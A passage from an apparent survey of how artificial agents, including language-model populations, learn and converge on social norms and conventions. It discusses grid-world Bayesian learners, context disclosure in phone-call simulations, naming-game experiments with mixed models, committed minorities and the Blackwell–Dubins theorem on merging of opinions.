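Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that the novice often mistook regularities of the environment for norms. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty. The novice assumes that other agents plan ahead, and agents under such a ban would have a good reason to keep the river clean, so it probably took the cleaning as evidence for the ban. An observer that could weigh competing explanations against each other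 would have attributed the cleaning to the cleaners' duty instead. An observer that only counted violations would have learned nothing about the ban, because the situation it covers never arose.

The novice also accepted norms that overlap logically. A ban on taking apples from someone else's territory implies eight other bans on the list, which cover the same apples but only when fewer than a certain number of other apples are nearby. Accepting these is harmless, since an agent that obeys the general ban obeys them anyway. It would be a mistake, though, to accept a stricter version of a real norm, because the novice would avoid things the community allows. Both count as errors in the precision figure, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan don't say how many of the extra rules would have changed the novice's behaviour. A score based on behaviour, like the one Cranefield and colleagues used for their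 Bayesian observer, would have separated the harmless rules from the mistakes.

Language models also learn extra rules. In *Reading the Room*, for example, the newcomers copied individual agents' habits along with the enforced norm. The causes of the extra rules are easier to trace in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents.

### A duty that is hard to fulfil

The novice had the opposite problem with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. After 300 steps, its average belief in this duty was only 0.4. To pay, the farmer had to chase its assigned cleaner, and it often failed, so the novice tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

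An average of 0.4 could also come from runs with opposite results. If the novice was nearly certain of the duty in 5 of the 13 runs and nearly certain there was no duty in the other 8, its average would be about 0.38. Two novices with identical priors would then have learned opposite norms because one happened to see the farmer catch up with the cleaner more often.

The mistake comes from the likelihood the novice assigns to payment by farmers who have a duty to pay. Suppose farmers who are trying to pay succeed half the time, and farmers with no duty to pay do so 5% of the time. A novice starts with a belief of 0.05 that the duty exists, then sees two payments and two missed deadlines. If it believes that a farmer with a duty would succeed 95% of the time, each payment multiplies the odds of the duty by 19 and each missed deadline divides them by 19, so its belief stays at 0.05. If it knows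 that such a farmer succeeds only half the time, each payment multiplies the odds by 10 and each missed deadline roughly halves them, so its belief rises to 0.59.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would recognise when people unintentionally fail to follow a norm and when they obey a prohibition by accident. Both require information about what others are able to do.

With all five norms in force, the agents collected more apples in total and few orchards dried up, whereas without the norms orchards dried up quickly. Most of this benefit seems to have come from the cleaning duties. The bans on picking apples where they were sparse had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

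### Passing norms to the next generation

A community's norms can last beyond the lives of its members only if newcomers learn them in time. To study this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put six agents in the game, two in each role, with fixed lifespans and staggered ages. Three were experienced at the start. Whenever an agent died, a novice with the same role replaced it and initially assigned each norm a probability of 0.05.

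The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone, so a novice could learn it from five other agents.

The groups were much worse at passing on obligations. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a new cleaner could learn the cleaners' duty only from the one other cleaner. Even with lifespans of 600 steps, the groups often forgot their obligations altogether, and agents that had once complied stopped doing so. This surprised the researchers, since a novice in the first experiment had needed only 300 steps.

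They suspect that sampling was partly responsible. The agents drew a new set of norms every 10 steps, and an agent halfway through cleaning the river gave up if the new set didn't include that duty. An agent with a belief of 0.7 in a duty has only a 0.49 chance of drawing it twice in a row, and 0.34 of drawing it three times in a row. A prohibition doesn't have this problem, because obeying it for 10 steps is useful evidence even if the agent ignores it for the next 10.

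The agents' assumption that everyone already knows the norms probably made the forgetting worse. When a novice neglects a duty it hasn't learned yet, the others assume it knows the norms and become less sure that the duty exists. They then neglect the duty more often themselves, which gives the next novice even less to learn from. Rerunning the experiment with thresholding would help show how much of the loss was due to sampling.

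*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that populations with established norms tend to keep them, and that new members adopt them. The conjecture relies on newcomers observing sanctions, and this game had none, so the lost obligations don't contradict it. If someone had scolded a cleaner for giving up, a novice who saw it could have learned of the duty even though the cleaner was neglecting it.

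### Three learners with no norms to learn

The last experiment had no experienced agents. Three learners, one in each role, started with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 norms. Every 15 steps, each learner drew a new set of norms to obey. At first, each set contained three or four norms on average, chosen more or less at random. But each learner assumed that the others' behaviour reflected shared norms, so it became more likely to obey the same norms, which gave the others more evidence for them.

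The ordinary and geometric means of the three learners' beliefs in a norm show agreement forming. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together, is high only if all three believe in the norm. If two learners hold a belief of 0.95 and the third holds 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.65 but the geometric mean is only 0.36. In the experiment, the ordinary mean rose gradually, and the geometric mean then rose sharply as the last doubters accepted the norm. The published curves cover only the five leading norms whose final belief reached 0.95, so they do not show how often the learners ended up disagreeing about other norms.

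According to the paper's summary, groups can converge even if their members' beliefs about the norms diverge at first. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because the appendix lists the same prior for every norm and no separate priors for the three learners. Their beliefs probably diverged because they had different roles, drew different norms, and each watched a different pair of agents. Two learners with strong and opposite convictions might take much longer to agree, or might never agree.

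The learners' sensors didn't differ either, since every agent could always see the full state of the game and everything the others did. The experiments therefore test differences in role and differences in prior belief between experienced agents and novices. A novice that couldn't see how dirty the river was would have had a harder task, since cleaners would have seemed to start work at random.

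### Agreement on useless rules

Many of the norms that emerged were useless. The most common were bans on moving when the river was more than 55% or 60% dirty and a duty for egalitarians to clean it, which each appeared in 8 of the 13 runs. (The appendix gives the frequency as "0.61%", but this must be a proportion.) In 6 runs, the learners adopted a ban on moving while facing east.

Such a rule can last because the agents have a built-in penalty for breaking norms. Once all three learners believe in the rule, moving while facing east is as bad for each of them as losing an apple, so they avoid it and keep confirming the rule to each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this a normative equilibrium, and note that a high enough penalty can make any set of norms stable once agents believe in it strongly enough.

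Useless rules can serve a purpose. *Reading the Room* points out that human communities also have "silly rules", such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which they enforce vigorously and which help keep their other norms stable. But groups can also settle on harmful rules. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri warn that agents who don't consider how their decisions affect others can develop norms that subjugate some agents. Their agents apply maximin, a principle from John Rawls's philosophy that gives priority to whoever is worst off.

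Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the method for simulated doctors, using records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. They suspect that useless norms arise partly because small groups of agents reinforce each other's behaviour, so that a population settles on several versions of its norms. To prevent this, their agents regularly try out the norms they believe in and adjust those beliefs to fit the results. The agents also change their beliefs more smoothly.

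The clinic had two real protocols, one requiring doctors to use three standard diagnostic tests and the other requiring them to attend regular teaching sessions. In a simulation with 20 agents and 5,000 steps, the agents' average belief in these protocols ended at 0.87 and 0.80, higher than for any of the made-up control norms.

This result is less impressive because the simulation rewarded agents for following the two real protocols and penalized them for breaking them. An agent could therefore learn almost directly whether a norm was real by trying it out. The same check might lead an agent to reject a genuine but arbitrary norm, such as which way a queue bends, if following it brought no reward.

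The 13 runs of the original experiment also show how easily separate groups can end up with different norms, even with the same kinds of learners, the same priors and the same game. For two runs picked at random, there is a 54% chance that only one group adopted the ban on moving while facing east. An agent that moved between two such groups would either appear to break the ban or see the others as breaking it.

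### When two communities mix

The assumption of shared norms works well when it is true, and it can become true among agents that all make it. Tan and Ong, who used the same assumption to model people, wondered how people with such varied priors converge on the same norms so quickly. One possible answer, based on Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners, is that people expect to share norms and adjust to each other until they do.

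The assumption misleads an observer who unknowingly watches two established communities with different norms. Suppose northerners and southerners use the same orchard, but northerners never take apples from someone else's territory and southerners always do. As in the earlier example, a novice multiplies its odds that there is a ban by 1.86 for each agent that walks on and by 0.68 for each that takes an apple. If the two communities are equally large, each pair of observations, one from each community, multiplies the odds by 1.27. After seeing 25 agents from each, the novice is more than 95% sure that the ban applies to everyone, and it sees every southerner as a rule-breaker.

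With these figures, the novice's belief in the ban rises if northerners make up more than 38% of the agents it sees and falls if they make up less. Suppose one novice visits at a time of day when 45% of the agents are northerners, and another when 30% are. After 100 observations, the first is 98% sure there is a ban and the second is almost certain there isn't. If they keep visiting at the same times, they will become more certain. Both are wrong, because the ban applies to only some of the agents.

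The novices could avoid this and still assume that everyone shares one set of norms if they could tell the communities apart by sight and consider norms that depend on an agent's community. Everyone can share the norm "Northerners must not take other agents' apples", even though it restricts only northerners. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list partly allows for such norms, since almost all its obligations depend on an agent's role. But none of its prohibitions do, so their novice could not learn a ban that covers only one group, even if that group were easy to recognize.

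If the communities look alike, the novice has to keep track of individuals. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) propose such a model for word meanings in *From partners to populations*. A speaker keeps separate expectations about each partner and general expectations about the community, and uses the general ones when meeting a stranger. This fits an earlier experiment in which people described pictures to a partner over several rounds and gradually shortened their descriptions. When a new partner took over, they went back to longer descriptions instead of assuming that the newcomer would understand the short ones. In another experiment, with groups of eight, people gradually carried over what they had agreed with earlier partners as they met more of the group.

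A novice that learned norms this way would start with a weak general belief about the ban and a separate belief about each agent it met. It would soon find that some individuals always take the apples and others never do, and could then look for what the members of each group have in common. But it would learn more slowly, because it could no longer treat everything it sees as evidence about a single set of norms. Alcaraz also lists detecting communities within a larger population among the research questions for norm-learning agents.

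## How mixed groups explain deviations and settle on a convention

When one agent takes an apple and another walks past it, a novice can't tell whether the two follow different norms or a single norm with an exception. The agent that took the apple could explain why, which would supply context the novice couldn't sense and might prevent a wrong inference. But some groups have no norm yet, so their members have to settle on one together.

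### Explaining a phone call in a meeting

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who takes a call during a meeting. If she says the call was from her sick father, her colleagues may excuse her. They may also learn that the norm against phones has an exception for urgent calls.

Each simulated society has 250 or 1,000 agents that decide whether to answer their owners' phones. Every agent starts with two lists of norms. Under the first, which depends on the place, agents should answer at home, at a party or in an emergency room, but not in a library or a meeting. Under the second, which depends on the caller, they should answer everyone except a stranger whose call isn't urgent. The lists conflict in 17 of the 40 combinations of place, caller and urgency, so agents often have to break one norm to follow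 the other.

In the new method, which the paper calls Poros, each call goes through these steps:

1. The agent answers or ignores the call.
2. It tells the people nearby how the caller is related to its owner and whether the call is urgent. It tells the caller where its owner is and how the people there are related to the owner.
3. The caller's agent and the neighbours' agents each work out what they would have done in that context.
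4. They sanction the agent according to whether it did the same.
5. The agents record the exchange and use their records to choose later actions.

Ajmeri and colleagues compared Poros agents with two simpler kinds. Fixed agents always follow the lists and choose at random when the lists conflict. Sanctioning agents learn from experience which action leads to better outcomes, but they share no context and judge others by the original lists. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents in a densely connected society. Results were similar in the other three networks.

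| Agents | Share who saw actions as compliant | Combined payoff per call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 52.7% | 0.56 |
| Sanctioning | 63.5% | 1.21 |
| Poros | 83.2% | 2.19 |

The share who saw a violation fell from 36.5% with sanctioning agents to 16.8% with Poros agents, so disclosure more than halved the occasions for a negative sanction. The rise in payoffs is less convincing, because the researchers scored neighbours differently in the two kinds of society. Someone who hears a phone in a meeting gets −1 in the societies without disclosure. In a Poros society, they get +1 for the same noise if they would have answered the call themselves.

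These agents gave equal weight to everyone's payoffs. When agents cared mostly about their own, the results were almost the same, with 82.0% seeing actions as compliant under Poros and 63.5% under sanctioning. When they cared more about their neighbours, the figures dropped to 48.4% and 41.3%, because the agents ignored calls they should have answered. The selfish agents tended to answer every call, so they may have agreed with each other mainly by giving up on quiet libraries, which the measure does not capture.

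Within each society in the study, all agents started with the same norms and weighed payoffs the same way. They differed in where they were, whom they knew and what they knew about each call. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure helps when observers lack information, but it didn't test whether disclosure helps when they have different norms. If one colleague thinks family emergencies outrank meetings and another thinks nothing does, Alice's explanation will satisfy only the first.

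### Honest and dishonest excuses

An invented example shows how much a newcomer can learn from excuses. The newcomer sees ten phones light up during meetings. People ignore seven of the calls and answer three. The newcomer gives equal priors to three possibilities:

- There is no norm, and people answer half of all calls.
- There is a blanket ban, and people answer 10% of calls.
- There is a ban with an exception, and people answer 90% of urgent calls and 10% of others.

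It also knows that 30% of calls are urgent. Without explanations, it assigns a posterior of 0.60 to the ban with an exception. If the three people who answered all truthfully say that their calls were urgent, the posterior rises to 0.96.

Suppose that half of the people who answer a call that isn't urgent pretend that it was. A newcomer who knows this will reach only 0.79 after hearing the same three excuses. If everyone who answered a call claimed that it was urgent, the excuses would be uninformative, and a newcomer who knew this would be back at 0.60. A newcomer who believed every excuse would still be at 0.96. Two newcomers can therefore learn different amounts from the same words, like the visitors who trusted Mary and Demarcus differently.

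The simulated agents never lie, but their payoffs would give them a reason to. An agent that answers a friend's casual call in a meeting could change a neighbour's payoff from −1 to +1 by claiming the call was urgent, and the model has no penalty for lying. The caller knows whether the call was urgent, so neighbours could ask the caller's agent to confirm the excuse. That would deter some lies, but it would also tell the caller more about the meeting.

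Ajmeri and colleagues leave lying to future work and are mainly interested in white lies that protect privacy. In their example, Bob says that his son is in hospital when the son is actually in drug rehab. This lie would hardly mislead a norm learner, because either way Bob has a serious family matter to deal with. Passing off a chat as an emergency is worse, because it gives the learner false evidence about when people may answer.

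Honest explanations also reduce privacy, both for the person explaining and for others. Alice, for example, tells her colleagues about her father's illness without asking him. An agent that explains why it ignored a call tells the caller where its owner is and something about who else is there. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that an agent should weigh the loss of privacy against the sanction it would otherwise face, but their simulated agents always disclose.

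Selective disclosure would also give observers a biased sample. People with embarrassing emergencies would tend to keep quiet and accept the scowls, so a newcomer might learn that the exception covers sick parents but not sons in rehab. One remedy is to disclose only a category, such as "family, urgent", which is roughly what the simulated agents do. The category is enough for the observer to learn the exception, although a vague excuse is easier to fake.

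### Groups with no norm to discover

The phone agents start with norms and work out what to do when these conflict. In other experiments, the group starts without norms and has to form a convention, which is one of several workable patterns that members follow because they expect each other to. For example, the first drivers on an empty island could settle on either side of the road, as long as they all chose the same one. A group forming a convention succeeds if its members agree, whereas a learner entering an established community has to find the norm already in force, as a newcomer to Britain has to learn to drive on the left.

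Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, simulated 225 drivers on a grid. Drivers repeatedly met in pairs, and each chose a side of the road. Both earned 4 points if they chose the same side and lost 1 if they didn't. The researchers considered a norm established when the average payoff reached 3.5, which means that both drivers chose the same side in about 90% of meetings.

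How quickly a group settled on a convention depended heavily on its learning method. Groups of Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action, took about 100 rounds. Groups using fictitious play, which count what others have done and choose the best reply, took about 50,000, and groups using a third method took about 1,000. In these comparisons, everyone in a group used the same method. In a mixed group of Q-learners and fictitious players, the Q-learners would probably favour one side long before the others did, and so might in effect choose the convention for everyone.

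Mixing learning rules can also change which outcome a group reaches. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) compares a rule in which agents copy whoever is doing best with one in which strategies spread according to how well they perform. In certain games, a population that mixed the two rules almost always reached a stable pattern of behaviour (an equilibrium) that populations using only one rule almost never reached. Researchers therefore can't always predict a mixed group's outcome by averaging the results for single-rule groups.

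Some theoretical results still hold when agents follow different behavioural rules. Newton (2021), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules*, showed that if each agent's rule has a property called asymmetry, the group's overall behaviour has it too. This property underlies the classic results about which conventions last.

Agents may also label the world differently, as the two library robots did near the doorway. In *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, Vouros (2015) gave simulated agents roles such as worker, boss and family member. They had to schedule meetings, but each role had its own names for the two available time periods and its own preference between them. An agent therefore had to learn which of its partner's names matched its own, and agree with its partner on a time. A wrong match led to a failed meeting and a low payoff, so the agents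 could discover these mistakes.

All the agents in a run used the same learning method, in one of two versions. With 100 agents and about four neighbours each, the version in which neighbours learned jointly took an average of 534 rounds for 90% of agents to agree and 901 for all of them to agree. With 200 agents, both versions reached 90% agreement, but neither reached full agreement within the limit of about 1,000 rounds. These results are encouraging for groups with different vocabularies, but the agents had only two periods to match up. They could also send each other proposed translations, whereas the library robots had no reason to suspect that they needed a translation.

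### Uniform groups of language models

Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models, usually with a naming game. In each round, two agents independently choose a name from a list, and both gain if their choices match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used populations of 24 agents and ten names. According to Anagnou and Salge, each agent saw its last five interactions, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The agents were not told that they belonged to a population, but the populations reliably converged on a shared name.

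All agents in a population ran on the same model, so they differed only in whom they had met and what had happened in those meetings. The names they settled on varied between runs, but populations had a collective bias towards certain names that individual agents did not show. This bias differed between models.

A larger population can increase this kind of bias. Suppose each agent has a 52% chance of initially choosing one word over another, and the group then adopts the majority's word. The favoured word wins about 58% of the time in a group of 25 but almost every time in a group of 10,001, because chance has much less influence on the majority in a larger group.

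Flint and colleagues (2026) found such thresholds for four models and eleven pairs of words. Above a certain size, which ranged from two to around ten thousand agents, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. For large populations, the researchers used simulated agents that copied the models' choice probabilities. Interaction didn't always strengthen individual preferences, and sometimes reversed them. Two large communities running on different models could therefore settle on different conventions every time, even if neither model's agents start with a noticeable preference.

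In the experiments with 24 agents, any two agents could meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. They tested eight networks and three memory lengths in 432 runs of up to 1,600 rounds each. All agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and those in the same run remembered the same number of interactions, so the only built-in difference between them was their position in the network.

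Within about 200 rounds, the typical run had three or fewer of the ten conventions left, but only a minority of runs had reached a single convention. Many groups kept several conventions to the end, especially in what the researchers call centralised networks, where neighbours form tight clusters.

Agents in such a group may hardly notice that it is divided. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 connections. If two clusters of eight follow different conventions and only two connections run between them, the agents will match in 22 of 24 meetings, or 92%. In the centralised networks, the actual success rate levelled off between 89% and 94%. An observer who watched only one cluster would infer that its convention held everywhere.

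Longer memories left more conventions standing in both kinds of network. They also had opposite effects on how quickly groups settled into their final state, which could include several conventions:

| Interactions remembered | Centralised networks | Decentralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 926 rounds | 419 rounds |
| 10 | 190 rounds | 615 rounds |

Agents with long memories commit quickly to the local convention when they are in a cluster, because the local evidence they remember is consistent. Where neighbourhoods overlap more, a long memory retains conflicting or outdated evidence. Agents that connected different parts of a network matched their partners least often, and a longer memory reduced their matches further.

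Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the agents' histories to two other models and asked each for its next choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. This suggests that a group combining these models might behave much like a group using only one, but the researchers didn't test such a mixed group.

### Groups that mix language models

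Saab and Abdallah (2026) combined different models in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. Groups of ten agents played for 200 rounds, choosing from ten invented labels. Agents saw none of their past interactions, up to their last three, or up to their last ten. The models came from the TinyLlama, Yi and Qwen families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

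When agents in uniform groups had a memory and met at random, every group agreed at some point in every run. Two of the Qwen models also agreed in the final round of all 18 runs, and Yi and TinyLlama did so in 17. Qwen2.5-14B kept losing agreement after reaching it, and agreed in the final round of only 6. Without a memory, no group ended in agreement.

The researchers then changed group membership. The table shows how many of three runs reached agreement when agents met at random and remembered three interactions.

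| Group | At some point | In the last round | Throughout the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen in three sizes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with two TinyLlama agents | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with two Yi agents | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Large and medium Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large and small Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three runs per group is very few, but the pattern also held when the software deliberately paired agents from different camps. Yi agents could coordinate with each other, so the problem was combining them with other families. In the last group in the table, when Yi agents had just seen a partner from another family use a label, they took it up only 1.5% to 3.0% of the time. The other models took up Yi's labels about as rarely, at 0.4% to 5.7%. The families met often enough to learn each other's labels, since each direction had around a thousand such opportunities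 under each of three pairing methods.

Part of the explanation is that the models respond differently to the same evidence. In separate tests, Saab and Abdallah showed each model three past interactions that all pointed to the same label, either "sol" or "vel", and ran 30 tests per label. Every Qwen model preferred the indicated label in all of them. Yi did so in 15 of the "sol" tests and 22 of the "vel" tests, and TinyLlama in all of the "sol" tests and none of the "vel" tests.

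Two agents running different sizes of the same model could choose different conventions from identical memories, because one gives more weight to the latest event. When two records supported one label and the most recent record supported another, Qwen2.5-14B chose the most recent label in 91.6% of tests, compared with 25.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. The library robots' update is also sensitive to order when a designer gives new answers a high weight.

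Agreement also depended on which agents met. In one set of experiments, ten agents running on four models met only partners whose preferences had been similar to their own in the previous round, and 17% of the runs with a memory ended in agreement. This rose to 25% when the same agents took part in each round but met random partners, and to 62% when the software also spread the same number of meetings more evenly across the group. Pairing agents that had just chosen different labels led to agreement in 78% of runs, although there were only 18 such runs. Even when all ten agents met a partner in every round, none of 27 runs ever reached agreement if the software matched them by similarity.

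A group can also mix starting attitudes. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulated fishing communities in which some agents began with an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one. The agents proposed and voted on a shared norm in every round, so the experiment tested whether the norm kept the community going rather than whether the agents would adopt one. Where fish were plentiful, the choice of language model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the proportion of altruists for 2%. The choice of model seemed to matter most, but each community ran on a single model, so the experiment did not test groups that mixed models.

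Among these experiments with language models, only Saab and Abdallah's put different models in the same group, and none gave agents different sensors. There is therefore some evidence that different models can fail to form a convention, but almost none about what happens when one agent can see something that another can't.

### Members who never change

A committed minority is a small part of a group that sticks to one option whatever the others do. Mukherjee and colleagues included a few drivers who each always chose one side of the road, and report that the side with more of these drivers was more likely to become the norm. Even a slight imbalance can determine which option a group adopts if the group is still undecided.

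In a simple model of a large group, a committed minority can overturn an established convention only if it makes up more than about 11.1% of the group. The minority always uses convention B. Everyone else starts with convention A, meets random partners, and copies whatever most of their last three partners did. If 10% are committed, B's share rises to about 17% and stops. If 12% are committed, it keeps rising until everyone uses B.

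Longer memories make the group harder to convert. If people copy the majority of their last five partners, the tipping point rises to 16.5%. In a group where half remember three partners and half remember five, it is about 13.9%. The members with shorter memories switch first, and their choices then persuade the rest.

Language models may not follow this pattern. In Saab and Abdallah's group of large and small Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama models, runs repeatedly ended with eight agents using "sol" and two using "vel", split by model family. In the simple model with a memory of three, a committed 20% would have converted everyone else. The two "vel" agents probably failed to do this partly because TinyLlama wouldn't adopt "vel" even after seeing it three times in a row. A tipping point calculated for one kind of learner can therefore be badly wrong for a group that includes another kind.

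### When agreement is a mistake

Agreement is enough to solve a convention game, but when a question has a correct answer, a group can agree on a wrong one. Saab and Abdallah tested this by replacing the invented labels with answers to multiple-choice questions. Six copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question over 20 rounds and saw their partners' answers but not their reasons. On 100 difficult questions, randomly paired groups agreed unanimously on the right answer in 13.8% of runs and on a wrong one in 27.8%. When agents met only partners with similar preferences, these figures fell to 8.0% and 18.0%. Average accuracy was about a third in both cases, so more mixing increased agreement but not accuracy.

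An established norm resembles these questions because the community has already fixed the answer. A single newcomer, like those in NormGym, can learn only from the residents, but several newcomers who arrive together can also learn from each other. The grid-world agents that assumed everyone shared their norms adopted useless rules by learning from each other, although there was no existing norm for them to get wrong.

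Suppose six delivery robots start out keeping right in a town where all the residents keep left, and each robot copies what most of the last five people or robots it met did. If three of every five meetings are with other robots, each robot sees a majority keeping right, so it continues to keep right and collides with residents. If the operator spreads the robots across the town so that four of every five meetings are with residents, they will all soon keep left.

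## Which disagreements more shared evidence removes

Spreading the delivery robots across the town works because each robot then gets most of its evidence from residents. More evidence would settle some of the disagreements in the eight cases, but it would leave others unchanged or make the two learners more certain of opposite norms. The table sorts the disagreements by source and assumes that both learners receive the same further observations.

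| Source | Cases that show it | Do more shared observations remove it? | How to detect it | What the learners would have to exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Ana and Ben, who expect rules to differ in scope | Usually | The same evidence multiplies both learners' odds by the same factor | Observations |
| Hypothesis space | The robot with no plan for the back staircase; the novice that assumes one set of norms for everyone | No | Even the best candidate predicts badly | The missing norm |
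| Context detection | The two library robots | Not if the detector keeps making the same mistake | The learners file one observation under different contexts | Context labels |
| Missing sensor | The car that can't see indicators; the observer that can't see rebukes; colleagues who don't know why Alice took a call | No | People act differently in what looks like the same situation | The missing readings, or at least a description of the sensor |
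| Trust in sources | The two visitors to the Flarps | No, and they can widen it | The same statements push the learners in opposite directions | Levels of trust and the grounds for them |
| Failure to use evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym; Yi agents among other models | Not reliably | A belief stays put while contrary evidence piles up | An argument that points to the neglected evidence |

### When different priors stop mattering

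The "usually" in the first row is based on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

The exact condition concerns what each learner considers possible. Let P and Q be the two learners' probability distributions over whole infinite sequences of observations. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives the modern statement:

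if P(E) = 0 implies Q(E) = 0 for every event E, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1

Here dₙ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two learners give any future event after seeing the same *n* observations. The learner with distribution Q is therefore certain that they will come to agree. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both learners are certain of this. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, put the condition more simply, as a requirement that the learners agree on which events are possible.

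The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out a special case that covers many norm learners. Two learners meet the condition if they share a likelihood, treat observations as independent once the norm is fixed, and have priors that rule out the same norms. Ana and Ben qualify because each gives some probability to both an all-staff rule and a rule for interns.

Another colleague, Cleo, gives the all-staff rule a prior of exactly 1. She also rules out everything that Ana rules out, so she is certain that Ana will come to agree with her once the manager rebukes somebody who isn't an intern. Ana isn't certain of this. If the rule covers only interns, Cleo will keep treating it as a coincidence that only interns are rebuked, however many rebukes she sees.

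Even where the theorem applies, full agreement can take a long time. QuantEcon simulates two learners who watch the same coin. Before the first flip, one gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After 600 flips, 64% of them heads, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 0.01. But dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers long-run events, such as whether heads will exceed 64% over the next million flips. Two robots could agree about the next library visitor well before they agreed about visitors in general.

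The theorem also doesn't apply if the world behaves in a way that both learners had ruled out.

### Five frowns

Two learners with identical priors can still violate the condition if their likelihoods differ. Suppose both sit in a reading room where somebody is talking, and watch whether the other readers frown. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that talking is prohibited.

The first learner takes frowns as rebukes. It expects a reader to frown with probability 0.8 under a prohibition and 0.2 otherwise. The second thinks people frown when they are struggling to concentrate, which happens more in rooms that allow talking. It expects a frown with probability 0.4 under a prohibition and 0.6 otherwise. Five readers in a row then frown:

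first learner: odds = (0.8/0.2)⁵ = 1,024, so the probability of a prohibition is 0.999

second learner: odds = (0.4/0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.13, so the probability of a prohibition is 0.12

Both agents have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Five more frowns would raise the first agent's probability of a prohibition above 0.99999 and lower the second's to 0.02. In the long run, if more than half of all readers frown, the first becomes certain that there is a prohibition and the second becomes certain that there is none. If fewer than half frown, their conclusions are reversed. They would avoid becoming certain of opposite conclusions only if exactly half of readers frowned.

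The theorem doesn't apply because the first learner expects the share of readers who frown to settle at 80% or 20%, and the second expects 60% or 40%. Each gives zero probability to the long-run rates that the other expects. Both consider any finite run of frowns possible, but QuantEcon shows that this isn't enough to reduce dₙ. When two learners' distributions have no long-run outcomes in common, dₙ stays at its maximum of 1 however much they observe.

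At least this conflict shows up in the data. If 60 of the next 100 readers frown, that result is about 35,000 times as probable under the second learner's rate of 0.6 as under the first learner's rate of 0.8. The first learner should then doubt its assumptions about frowns.

### Agreeing on predictions but not on the norm

Suppose instead that the second learner reverses the first one's probabilities, expecting a frown with probability 0.2 under a prohibition and 0.8 otherwise. Both learners now think the long-run rate of frowns is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, so they will always make the same predictions about frowns. Yet after five frowns, the first gives a prohibition a probability of 0.999 and the second gives it 0.001. No number of frowns could show which of them is right, so they need another kind of evidence, such as a sign on the wall.

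The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is about predictions, so it allows learners to agree on what they expect to observe and still disagree about the norm. For them to agree on the norm, the rival norms must also predict different observations, and the learners must agree on which observations each norm predicts.

Learners who share a likelihood can still disagree if the evidence doesn't distinguish between the norms they are considering. For example, when the only two routes go through London and Amsterdam, a ban on London and an obligation to go through Amsterdam predict the same journeys. If one learner starts at 3 to 1 for the ban and another at 3 to 1 for the obligation, they will keep those odds however many journeys they see.

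Learners' own beliefs sometimes prevent the informative observation from occurring. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, note a similar problem in game theory, where players can disagree forever about situations that never arise, and superstitions can survive. The no-go areas that Claude Opus 5 invented in NormGym may have lasted partly for this reason. A newcomer that keeps out of a permitted area never learns first-hand that entering it draws no penalty. Somebody has to test such a rule, which is risky if the rule is real.

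### Lasting doubt about what a signal means

The learners in the frowns example never question the frown rates they assume. If frowns settled at 70%, which neither expects, each would attribute the discrepancy to chance, no matter how long the record grew. Acemoglu and colleagues find this implausible. They point out that nuclear residue at three sites would look like strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in a country would make people doubt the measurements.

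They therefore study learners that are unsure how often a signal occurs in each state of the world. With unlimited evidence, such a learner knows the true rate of frowns, and its odds become:

posterior odds = prior odds × f(rate | prohibition) / f(rate | no prohibition)

The function f measures how strongly the learner expected that rate in advance. Two learners with different expectations can therefore reach different conclusions from the same rate, even when chance no longer plays a part.

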